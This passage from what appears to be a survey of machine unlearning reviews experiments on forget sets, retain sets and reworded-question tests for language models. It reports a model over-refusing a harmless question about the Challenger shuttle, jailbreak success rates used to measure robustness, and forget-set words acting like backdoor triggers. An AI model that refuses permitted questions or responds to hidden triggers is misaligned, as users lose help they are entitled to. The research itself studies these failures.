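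The contribution of the extra neurons is less certain. When Schoepf and colleagues kept the continued unlearning but replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data, the score was still 69.8, against 56.4 for NPO alone. About four fifths of REM's advantage over NPO therefore doesn't depend on redirection. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that a later method, RELOAD, also works from a short list, correcting a model when the developer has identified 10 percent of the corrupted data. RELOAD estimates the forget set's gradient by subtracting the retain set's gradient from one the developer saved at the end of training, then resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set.

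Ordinary data can have the same effect as undiscovered poison. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added slightly altered copies of some images to the training data of image classifiers, and paraphrases of some question-answer pairs to the data of a language model. They then unlearned only the originals. Most methods left the copies' influence in place, which could keep the originals recoverable, even when the researchers retrained an image classifier from scratch. Xu and colleagues conclude that retraining can fall short of the definition of unlearning. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, retraining is still perfect data deletion, but it fails as concept removal.

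### Fifteen facts about an invented author

A person who asks a company to remove their details from a language model can't see which details the model has learned. Their request may omit some that it has learned and include others that it hasn't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this forget-set misalignment in *Confess What You Know* and study both errors in a controlled experiment.

The researchers chose 20 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU as targets and used 15 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 of the 15 facts about each target, and on all 20 available facts about each of the other 180 authors. For each target, the forget set contained five of the 10 facts that the model had learned and omitted the other five. The researchers saved the five facts that the model had never learned for a second run. They used gradient ascent without a retain term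 and tracked the mean probability that the model gave to the right answer.

| Updates | Requested facts | Omitted facts, same authors | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| 48 | 0.327 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |

The drop was 0.683 for the requested facts, 0.372 for the omitted facts, and 0.337 for facts about other authors. The last two drops were similar, so nearly all of the loss in the omitted facts was general damage rather than forgetting that had spread from the requested facts to the author's other facts. If the target concept was everything about the author, this is clear under-forgetting.

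In the second run, the forget set also included the five facts per author that the model had never learned. After 60 updates, the requested facts were at 0.292, not much lower than in the first run, but the facts about other authors had fallen to 0.412. Faster forgetting doesn't explain this drop, because after 48 updates the requested facts were still at 0.350, above their final level in the first run, and the facts about other authors had already fallen to 0.435.

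The difference is smaller in the study's ROUGE-L recall scores, which measure how much of the right answer appears in the text the model writes. For other authors, recall ended at 0.640 in the first run and 0.609 in the second. The never-learned facts greatly reduced the model's confidence in answers it should have kept, but it could still produce most of what it had in the first run.

### The gradient diagnostic

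Kim and colleagues explain both results with a calculation that applies to any set of examples D. Let g_F be the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and let g_D be the corresponding gradient for D. One step of gradient ascent with step size η adds ηg_F to the parameters. For a small step, the loss on D then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F,\, g_D\rangle$$

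The brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, forgetting F also harms D, and if it is near zero, D is almost unaffected.

Suppose a model has three parameters. The first affects only the requested facts, the second affects only the omitted ones, and the third affects every answer about any author. The gradients might be (3, 0, 1) for the requested facts, (0, 3, 1) for the omitted facts and (0, 0, 1) for facts about other authors. The inner product of the first gradient with itself is 10, and with each of the others it is 1. A gradient step to unlearn the requested facts therefore harms the omitted facts no more than it harms facts about other authors, even though the requested and omitted facts concern the same person.

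Adding never-learned facts with a gradient of (0, 0, 5), and giving the two halves of the forget set equal weight, makes the combined gradient (1.5, 0, 3). Its inner product with the requested facts falls from 10 to 7.5, and its inner product with other authors' facts rises from 1 to 3, so the update has less effect on the intended target and does three times as much damage elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues recalculated these quantities at every step. The predicted harm to the omitted facts stayed close to the predicted harm to facts about other authors throughout, while the predicted harm to the requested facts rose sharply relative to that for other authors. In the second run, the never-learned facts had a far larger inner product with the facts about other authors than the requested facts did. The diagnostic applies only to a single small step, so the measured probabilities remain the evidence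 for what happened over the whole run.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss may explain why facts that the model doesn't know have such an effect. As with the bird images, its size is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the word. A memorized word with p = 0.995 has a gradient of size 0.005, while an unfamiliar word with p = 0.3 has one of size 0.7, which is 140 times as large. The model has no specific memory of the unfamiliar answer, so the update mostly changes parameters that the model also uses for other answers. NPO wouldn't prevent this at the start, because its ratio r begins at 1 for both known and unknown facts.

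The researchers also examined three larger forget sets, each compiled without access to the training data. Facts that the model had never learned made up 91, 68 and 54 percent of these sets, and the loss on unrelated facts rose by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. The last set came from CONFS, a procedure that queries the model to identify facts it has learned. The sets also differed in other ways, so the trend supports the explanation but doesn't show that the unlearned facts caused the larger losses. Forgetting hardly spread to omitted facts with any of the three sets.

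### When a few examples are enough

Other experiments suggest that a small forget set can remove a great deal of knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a coreset, a small part of the forget set that works about as well as the full set. They applied RMU to the language model Zephyr-7B and tested it on the WMDP biosecurity questions, which have four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent. Accuracy fell from 64.7 percent to 30.5 percent after unlearning with the full forget set, and to 28.0 percent with a random 5 percent of the set. General knowledge declined little in either case.

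With 1 percent of the examples, RMU needed more than 70 passes through the data to match one pass through the full set. The model therefore still processed roughly 70 percent as much text, with much more repetition. The effect also appeared with NPO and on MUSE, a benchmark based on news articles and the Harry Potter books. More elaborate ways of choosing the examples did little better than choosing them at random.

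To find out why so few texts were enough, Pal and colleagues had another language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity. They deleted everything else and trained on the keywords for 300 epochs, which produced most of the drop in accuracy. They infer that a few influential words cause much of the forgetting, and that these benchmarks may be easier than they look. Unlearning with fewer examples was about as resistant to adversarial prompts as unlearning with more, but in some cases later training on arithmetic problems restored the lost knowledge faster.

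Forgetting can also extend to material that the forget set doesn't contain. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports tests of two language models on 122 questions that were withheld as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these questions as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, found that the effect of unlearning spread more widely between kinds of harm. They randomly drew 100 of the 200 standard harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection for testing safety, and obtained a harmful answer to each from a model without safety training. They then used several methods to make these answers less likely, with 1,000 harmless conversations as a retain set, and tested the results on the other 100 requests. Before this training, ten handwritten jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards,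 succeeded on 67.8 percent of attempts with Llama-3.1-8B. Training on refusals alone lowered this to 54.3 percent, while an extension of NPO lowered it to 0.8 percent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that harmful answers have much in common. Many begin with the same kind of agreement, and some practical steps recur in different crimes. The model's internal representations of harmful answers also form a cluster separate from those of harmless ones. Removal worked least well for open-ended requests that draw on scattered knowledge, such as a request for a post calling disabled people a burden on the economy.

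A random half of HarmBench probably includes many kinds of harm, so the main experiment tests whether forgetting extends to new requests in a varied collection. This is easier than extending it from one crime to all the others, though the paper's title suggests a model that unlearns theft and thereby loses bomb-making. A developer who wanted the model to refuse all dangerous requests would welcome the spread, while one who wanted to remove only the listed instructions would call it over-forgetting.

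Some of the spread was clearly unwanted. The extension of NPO raised wrongful refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 4.0 to 29.6 percent in Llama. Circuit Breaker, a method that pushes the internal representation of a harmful answer toward a right angle with its original direction, raised them only to 5.2 percent with the same examples, and handwritten jailbreaks succeeded against it just 3.9 percent of the time. How far the forgetting went beyond the target therefore depended on the algorithm as well as the forget set.

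### Pruning the list on purpose

If forgetting spreads within a topic, a developer might deliberately leave some examples out of the forget set. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found that unlearning did more damage to other knowledge when the examples in the forget set were widely scattered in the model's internal representations. UPCORE removes the 10 percent of examples that are easiest to separate from the rest, then applies an ordinary unlearning method to what remains.

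The test used Llama-3.1-8B and six topics of simple factual prompts for the model to complete, such as "The capital of France is". The model forgot most of the pruned facts anyway. Its score on them, where 1 means a complete match with the right answer, fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent, 0.127 with refusal training and 0.231 with NPO. Leaving out a random 10 percent gave similar results.

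The same spread affected facts that the model should have kept. After ten epochs of gradient ascent, Patil and colleagues also tested facts close to the topic but outside it. The score on these facts was 0.820 in the original model, 0.144 after unlearning the full set and 0.190 after unlearning the pruned set. The score on the retained topic fell less, from 0.546 to 0.430 with the pruned set, so general damage explains only part of the loss on nearby facts. Forgetting did follow the topic, unlike in the TOFU experiment, but it also reached facts outside the topic. Pruning improved the balance between forgetting and retention but did not prevent this loss.

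### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what happens to the examples missing from the forget set. In corrective unlearning, they remain in the retain set, so retraining teaches them again. In the coreset experiments, the unused 95 percent of the original forget set was not added to the retain set, which typically consists of text unrelated to the target, so nothing retaught the model biosecurity while it unlearned. An incomplete forget set is therefore most harmful when the missing examples end up in the retain set.

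This can't explain why forgetting failed to spread in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which had no retain set. Regularity is a better explanation. An invented author's birthplace doesn't help predict the title of their second novel, so a model that has learned five facts about the author can rarely guess a sixth. By contrast, texts on biosecurity share vocabulary and background knowledge, and harmful answers share phrases and steps. In the gradient diagnostic, the gradients of such examples have large inner products with one another, while facts about an invented author have little in common beyond what they share with facts about everyone else.

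But forgetting spreads to whatever the examples share, which may not be the target concept. If it follows keywords, the model may lose knowledge about vaccines along with knowledge about weapons. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of damage with 352,961 multiple-choice questions, generated from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from 584 topics in the WMDP biosecurity questions. All eight unlearning methods tested did the most damage close to the target. With most of them, accuracy recovered farther away, but with GradDiff it stayed low at every distance. Each method produced almost the same curve of accuracy against distance on four families of language model, which suggests that the method largely determines the pattern of damage.

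Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped much more on the WMDP questions than on the nearest Wikipedia questions. They take this as evidence that the methods suppress particular phrasings rather than the underlying concepts. This is possible, but the standard WMDP forget set for biology contains research papers, not the test questions. The Wikipedia questions may also be more elementary, in which case a model could answer them without the specialist knowledge it had lost.

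The coreset effect shows that 5 percent of a forget set produces about the same result as the whole set, but both results may be equally far from what the developer meant. It therefore doesn't prove that a few examples specify the concept. In the chess example, a random handful of the English questions would have worked as well as the full list, but would have been just as ambiguous about French prose. Pal and colleagues suspect that the effect would diminish if the examples were independent. Independence wouldn't be enough if the examples all came from the same narrow kind of text, because they would still repeat the same information.

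The way a model first learned the facts also matters. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught language models the same facts about invented people in different forms. In one experiment, models read either a single description of each fact or three paraphrases. In tests with wording that the models hadn't seen in training, later unlearning was at least as selective with the paraphrases as with the single description in 44 of 48 comparisons.

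In another experiment, the models learned the facts from biographies that mixed many details together. The researchers scored unlearning so that 0.5 means that forgotten and retained facts fade at the same rate, and higher values mean more selective forgetting. They removed facts from Llama-2-7B by gradient ascent, using one newly worded description of each fact:

| How the model learned the facts | What the forget set covered | Score |
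|---|---|---|
| One separate description per fact | Scattered facts | 0.62 |
| Mixed biographies | Scattered facts | 0.50 |
| Mixed biographies | Everything about 12 people | 0.56 |
| Biographies with one fact per sentence | Scattered facts | 0.61 |

When the model had learned the facts from mixed biographies, unlearning scattered facts erased the facts meant to be kept as quickly as the targeted ones. Removing all the facts about particular people worked somewhat better, presumably because facts the model had learned together tended to fade together. This tendency makes it easier for a developer to remove everything about a person but harder to remove a home address while keeping a career history.

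Kim and colleagues taught their model each fact as a separate question and answer, which may partly explain why they found that forgetting doesn't spread to the other facts about a person. Language models usually learn about real people from running text, so forgetting might spread further for real people than it did for the invented authors. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on all of the facts, and left knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to later work.

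## Experiments that change the retain examples

Forgetting spreads from the forget set to whatever its examples share, and the retain set has to stop it. One more term in the gradient diagnostic shows how. If the retain loss has weight λ and gradient g_R, a small step changes the loss on any set of examples D by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D) \approx \eta\left(\langle g_F, g_D\rangle - \lambda\,\langle g_R, g_D\rangle\right)$$

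A retained example therefore protects D only to the extent that its gradient overlaps with D's. Suppose one parameter affects answers to every question that contains the word "Challenger", another affects answers to every question that begins "How many seconds", and a third affects general knowledge. A question about the Challenger disaster might have the gradient (2, 2, 0), and one about the Dodge Challenger car might have (2, 0, 1). Their inner product is 4, so forgetting the disaster harms the answer about the car. With λ = 1, retaining a question about Usain Bolt's sprint time, with gradient (0, 2, 1), lowers the harm only from 4 to 3. Retaining a question about the Challenger Deep, with gradient (2, 0, 1), lowers it from 4 to −1, so the answer about the car is no longer harmed.

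Retained examples can also take effect late. If the retain loss compares the model with its original version, g_R is zero at the start because the two are identical. The loss begins to correct the model only after performance on the retained examples has started to degrade.

### Which neighbours to keep

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that forgetting did the most damage to questions with the same sentence form as the forget questions. Questions close in meaning to the target, which seem the obvious ones to protect, were damaged less. In an example from *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026), a model that has to forget when the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi was born may also get worse at saying when Donald Trump was born.

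Bushipaka and colleagues compared two other kinds of neighbour. Direct neighbours are things linked to the person, such as Varchi's birthplace, Florence. Indirect neighbours are other people in the same profession. They taught Llama-3.1-8B about 20 little-known people, then removed 98 question-answer pairs about them. With GradDiff and NPO, the model forgot less when the retain set contained only indirect neighbours than when it contained only direct ones. They recommend using both kinds. They couldn't test sentence form separately, because they had written the new retain questions in a form similar to the forget questions.

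They also recommend against the common practice of drawing one retained example for each forget example. With 98 forget questions and four passes, this uses at most 392 of their 1,801 retained questions. Cycling through the whole pool worked better, and they prefer a version that matches each person's forget questions with that person's neighbours. However, cycling also repeats the forget questions about 18 times per pass, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more varied retained examples from the effect of more training.

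In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built a much larger set for 20 famous people, with about 91,000 retained questions. Each target has ten neighbours, who are people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it. This rule would exclude Florence as a neighbour for Varchi, since Florence is not a person and, as Bushipaka and colleagues point out, its page doesn't link back to his. Choi and colleagues call training on neighbours critical. In their tests, NPO scored zero for retained quality without retained data and 46.6 with it, while the original model scored 51.2. These results show that retained data helps, but not that choosing close neighbours does.

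A more direct comparison suggests that the choice of neighbours matters less. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced a purpose-built neighbour set with general Wikipedia text. Forgetting hardly changed, and the average score on neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with GradDiff and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a related method.

### Sixteen degrees of closeness

The Challenger questions come from SUITE, a dataset Peleg and colleagues designed to draw a much finer boundary between what a model should forget and what it should retain. It also covers the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, with 25 facts to forget for each topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if no direct, reverse or indirect question about it, however worded, gets the model to give the answer.

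The retain questions fall into 16 tiers, except for the general-knowledge questions and those that share only a sentence form or a word with the forget set. Tier 0 covers the shuttle Challenger but not its loss, and tier 15 is the most distant. Training includes half of the questions from tiers 0 to 10 and none from tiers 11 to 15.

For comparison, Peleg and colleagues built a training set modeled on an older benchmark. Its forget questions are all direct, and its retain questions come only from tiers 1 to 5, so they concern other space missions. The table shows the percentage of retained questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly after training on this set. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. JensUn is the method by Singh and colleagues that preserves the original model's output distribution, and JensUn++ is its successor.

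| Method | MMLU | General knowledge | Same sentence form | Shared words | Tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 56.8 | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| NPO | 56.7 | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 |
| RMU | 57.2 | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 |
| JensUn | 58.3 | 88 | 24 | 64 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 58.5 | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 |

MMLU accuracy barely changed under any method, but after four of the five methods the model answered no tier 0 questions correctly. JensUn++ did not measurably hurt performance on the sentence-form or shared-word questions, but when asked for the year of the shuttle's first flight, the model replied that it could not verify the information. Nothing in the older retain set mentioned the shuttle, so the examples fitted removing everything about the Challenger as well as they fitted removing only the disaster, and refusing was a reasonable interpretation of them.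 The refusal is the study's clearest case of a failure that came from the retain examples. After training with the same method on SUITE, which includes tier 0 questions, the model answered nine of the 25 tier 0 test questions correctly (36 percent), compared with eleven for the original model.

The older benchmark's test would have missed the problem because it measures retention with reworded versions of the retain questions used in training. On these, the NPO model scored 76.5 percent and the original model 27.7 percent, because the retain loss had trained the NPO model on the answers. On new questions from the same tiers, the NPO model scored 20.8 percent and the original model 36.0 percent.

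### What better data fixed

The next table compares training on the two datasets. "Recoverable" means the percentage of the 25 facts that at least one question of the given type revealed. The retained score covers all categories of retain question. All scores come from the same SUITE test.

| Method | Recoverable by reverse questions, older data → SUITE | Recoverable by any question, older data → SUITE | Retained accuracy, older data → SUITE |
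|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 8 → 0 | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 92 → 0 | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| RMU | 100 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

The original model's retained accuracy was 51.1 percent, and all 25 facts could be recovered from it. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of method.

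The retain set doesn't explain all of these gains. SUITE also adds reverse questions to the forget set, which is the most likely reason NPO stopped answering them, especially since its retained accuracy didn't improve. The training settings changed too. GradDiff's step size was ten times smaller with SUITE than with the older data, and smaller than either of the step sizes reported for the older data. The smaller step size may explain part of the rise from 23.8 to 45.2 percent.

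Good data isn't always enough. After RMU trained on SUITE's forget set, which contains reverse questions, new reverse questions still recovered 96 percent of the facts. The largest step size in the search cut the share of facts that any question could recover to 76 percent, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy to 23.5 percent, about the level of guessing. Missing examples can't explain these results, but RMU may be poorly suited to short questions, since it had worked well on biosecurity questions when the forget set consisted of research papers.

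The same examples can also give different results depending on how the developer combines them. Peleg and colleagues normally matched each retain question with a forget question of the same format. Without this pairing, the share of facts that at least one question could recover rose from 4 to 40 percent for GradDiff, from 12 to 28 percent for NPO and from 0 to 12 percent for JensUn. Retained accuracy showed no clear trend.

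Leaving out one category of retain question at a time had much smaller effects on JensUn++. Omitting the questions that share only their sentence form had the largest effect. The reported percentages imply that the model then answered 315 of the 650 retained test questions correctly, down from 328. Nine of the 13 lost answers were in tiers 1 to 10, and only two were to questions of the same sentence form. The result fits Chang and Lee's finding that sentence form matters, but a difference of 13 answers is weak support.

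### How JensUn++ uses the two sets

JensUn++ trains the model to refuse questions from the forget set and to keep its original output distribution on the retain set. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

which stays bounded however different the two distributions are. The forget loss therefore can't grow without limit, as it can under gradient ascent.

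Ordinary refusal training only teaches a model how to begin its reply. JensUn++ also teaches it to switch to a refusal after it has started giving the old answer. Half of the time, the refusal comes immediately. Otherwise, it follows the first i tokens (words or parts of words) of the old answer, with a probability proportional to 1/i. If the old answer is "73 seconds" and each word is one token, the refusal comes after "73" in a third of all cases and after "seconds" in a sixth. When Peleg and colleagues dropped the delayed refusals, at least one question could still recover the old answer for 48 percent of the facts, even though the training loss had fallen almost to zero.

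The method also adjusts the balance between the two losses as training proceeds. At first the forget loss has much larger gradients, because the model still matches its original version on the retain set. Later the retain loss dominates. JensUn++ multiplies the forget loss by

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert + \epsilon}$$

where g_f and g_r are here the gradients with respect to the model's output scores and ε is a small constant. This keeps the two contributions at a similar scale.

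In a harder test, the Llama model had to forget all four topics one after another. On average, 3 percent of the facts remained recoverable, and accuracy on retained knowledge fell from 53.2 to 51.6 percent. Questions in French and Spanish and several kinds of jailbreak, none of which had appeared in training, recovered no further facts. Tier 0, the knowledge closest to the target, was still the hardest to retain, with accuracy falling from 44.0 to 38.7 percent. Since the method trains refusals, these results don't show whether it removes the facts from the model or only suppresses them.

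### A word as a trigger

Peleg and colleagues also looked at ten questions that use the word "Challenger" but are unrelated to the disaster. After training on the older data, RMU answered all ten with gibberish. When asked which American carmaker produces the Challenger, it wrote a string of disconnected phrases, but it answered "Dodge" when the question had "challenger" in lower case. JensUn inserted "No", the first word of its refusal, into six of its ten answers, but into only two when "challenger" was in lower case. NPO brought up the disaster twice. JensUn++ answered fluently throughout.

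RMU had also nearly made the model forget the word "Challenger" instead of the event, an example of shortcut unlearning in a language model. Direct questions, which name the Challenger, recovered only 4 percent of the facts, but adding indirect questions, which don't name it, raised this to 80 percent. The retain set had no examples containing the word, so the data didn't penalize the shortcut. Including a few may be enough to discourage it. Omitting SUITE's shared-word questions made little difference to JensUn++, possibly because the tier 0 questions also contain the name.

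*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports the same weakness in models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The researchers replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. The new option is usually implausible, so it shouldn't make a question harder. But accuracy was on average 23.3 percent lower than the original model's for RMU and two variants, and 43.3 percent lower for six methods based on NPO and similar losses. The largest drop was 58.4 percent, enough to take a model from 60 percent accuracy to the level of guessing.

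The retain set in these experiments was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles released in 2016, four years before SARS-CoV-2 was named. The term therefore appeared in the forget set but not the retain set, just as "Challenger" did in the older data.

The paper compares unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in its input. RMU teaches the model to map forget-set words to a random direction, so those words can act as triggers in harmless questions. The paper's analysis treats a forget word as small random noise with variance η in one layer's activations. To a first approximation, the resulting change in the output is

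$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^{\top}J)$$

where J measures how sensitive the output is to that layer. More noise should therefore produce more wrong answers. Consistent with this, RMU lost more accuracy on the altered questions when the researchers increased c, the length of its random target.

The proposed remedy adds random noise to the original model's activations or outputs on retained text before using them as targets for the retain loss. This should make the unlearned model less sensitive to small disturbances. On average, adding the noise recovered 66.3 percent of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variants (though only 34.2 percent for RMU itself) and 51.7 percent for the other methods. Scores on the hazardous questions stayed about the same. The accompanying theorem is weaker than these results, since its estimate of the probability that the noise cancels a trigger's effect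 never exceeds one half. But the experiment shows that a developer can reduce the problem without changing the retained examples.

### How an average hides the damage

Adding nearby examples to the retain set creates a conflict when they resemble the forget set so closely that the same update affects both. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* using CIFAR-100, whose 100 image classes form 20 groups of five. Their network predicted only the group. They wanted it to stop recognizing aquarium fish as fish while still recognizing the other four kinds of fish and the 95 classes in other groups. The table gives accuracy on test images. DELETE is an earlier method that trains the network on altered versions of its own outputs. The last column is a weighted average of the two before it.

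| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Other groups | All retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

Judged by the forgotten class and the average over retained classes, DELETE beats SCRUB. But DELETE has almost stopped recognizing fish of any kind, while SCRUB still recognizes more than half of the others. If a share w of the retained test lies close to the target, the fall in the average is

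$$w\,d_{\text{near}} + (1-w)\,d_{\text{far}}$$

where d_near and d_far are the falls in accuracy close to the target and far from it. For DELETE, w is only 4/99, so a fall of 77 points on the other fish lowers the average by about 3 points. Tier 0 makes up an even smaller share of SUITE's retained test, 25 of 650 questions. Losing all eleven of the original model's correct answers there would lower the overall score by only 1.7 points.

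Cheng and colleagues' method first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on distant retained examples constant. It then repairs performance on nearby retained examples, using only the part of their gradient that is perpendicular to the gradients for the forget set and the distant examples. To a first approximation, this repair does not change the average loss on either the forget set or the distant examples.

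Keeping the average constant was not enough, however. During the repair, the network began to recognize some of the aquarium fish again, while the loss on others rose to compensate. The same weakness made gradient ascent uneven in the Waterbirds experiment. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalize changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the losses from before the repair (a₁ to a_N) and the current losses (b₁ to b_N) by size and compute the Wasserstein distance:

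$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

If two images each have a loss of 5 and the repair changes the losses to 0 and 10, the average loss is still 5, but the distance between the old and new losses is 5. Without a penalty on this distance, the network still recognized 14.3 percent of the aquarium fish in the test images.

The entanglement also appeared in text. The researchers trained a classifier on sentences about minority groups to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to undo this. SalUn cut the share of these toxic sentences that the classifier mislabeled from 78.1 to 12.4 percent, but accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people fell from 95.5 to 57.6 percent. The two-stage method cut mislabeling to 14.3 percent, with accuracy on the harmless sentences at 85.9 percent. In both tasks, labels already identified which retained examples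 were close to the target, whereas developers of language models would have to find those examples themselves.

The fish task also requires more than data deletion. A network retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognize many of them as fish because it had learned about other kinds. Cheng and colleagues chose to minimize accuracy on the forgotten class rather than match a retrained network, which increases the conflict with nearby examples.

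### Harmless questions in dangerous company

A model can also seem to have kept its knowledge until a question comes with text from the forgotten domain. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models which pigment makes plants green. After RMU, the model correctly named chlorophyll, but when a preface about biosecurity came before the question, its reply degenerated into "This is a saaaa". MMLU can't detect this kind of failure because its questions have no such preface.

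For a larger test, they placed a hazardous WMDP question before an MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. They also used the altered questions with a forget-set term among the options. These results are for Zephyr-7B, averaged over ten runs. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU to make the forgetting harder to undo.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU with a forget-set term | MMLU after a WMDP question |
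|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% |

Of the three unlearning methods, RMU-LAT scored best on ordinary MMLU and worst on both altered versions. Some developers might accept a model that becomes useless after a question about weapons, but they would probably object if it couldn't help a student whose biology question mentioned biosecurity.

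RA² stands for Retain-Anchored Attraction. Instead of pushing forget-set activations towards a random direction, as RMU does, it pulls them towards activations that the model uses for retained text. It first selects 5,000 representative activations, called anchors, from the retain set. For each activation u from the forget set, it finds the three nearest anchors r_j and minimizes

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j\,\bigl(1-\cos(u, r_j)\bigr)$$

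where the weights α_j are larger for closer anchors. A second loss keeps the activations for retained text unchanged in a later layer. The later layers should then receive something they can process normally, even when the input contains material from the forgotten domain.

Ling and colleagues tested this explanation by pushing forget-set activations away from the anchors instead of pulling them closer, with the same strength. Attraction and repulsion gave nearly the same average accuracy on the hazardous questions (30.6 and 29.3 percent) and on MMLU (56.8 and 57.2 percent). But accuracy on MMLU questions that followed a hazardous question was 44.6 percent with attraction and 25.9 percent with repulsion. Both models had the same forget and retain sets, so the difference came from the algorithm.

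### Twenty-five retained examples

RA² also seems to need little retained data. Ling and colleagues cut its retain set from 500 WikiText passages to 25 and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. "Harmful cue" in the table refers to another test, which puts a short phrase related to the forgotten domain before a harmless question.

| Retained passages | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question | Harmless questions after a harmful cue |
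|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6% | 41.8% | 56.3% |
| 250 | 52.9% | 44.2% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| 50 | 54.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 56.0% | 51.8% | 48.4% |

The MMLU scores show no clear harm from using fewer passages. This doesn't conflict with the SUITE results, because the experiment varied the number of passages but not their kind. Neither version included examples chosen to lie just outside the hazardous topics. If 25 passages of general text are enough to keep the model working, another 475 may add little, just as extra English chess questions added nothing to the chess developer's forget set.

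In the two tests closer to the target, accuracy after a harmful cue fell by about 8 points when the retain set shrank from 500 passages to 25, while accuracy after a WMDP question rose by 10 points. Weaker forgetting could also explain the rise. In a separate test, Ling and colleagues reduced the attraction so much that the model still answered 62.7 percent of the hazardous biology questions correctly, and its accuracy on MMLU questions after a WMDP question was 54.4 percent, close to the original model's. The comparison of retain-set sizes doesn't include scores on the hazardous questions, so it doesn't show whether the model with 25 passages had forgotten less.

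## Tests of language models with reworded questions

Researchers can also keep the same examples and test the model with different questions that have the same answer. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives the example of Stephen King's birth in 1947. A model trained to forget the answer to "When was Stephen King born?" may still give it when a tester rephrases the question, leaves a blank to fill in, or offers several dates to choose from. The tester can move further from the examples by translating the question, asking when the author of *Carrie* was born, or describing King without naming him.

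If the model answers a reworded question correctly, it may have lost only a particular wording of the fact and not the fact itself, which would be a case of the wrong target. Other explanations are possible, and few of the tests can distinguish between the explanations.

### Paraphrases and worst-case scoring

Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model answers no paraphrase of the question correctly. They wrote 100 questions about five historical events, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. They chose dates, names and places as answers because these are hard to guess. Three language models wrote five paraphrases of each question. The researchers asked each paraphrase on its own and again after three randomly chosen questions and answers from the retain set, which make the model more likely to answer.

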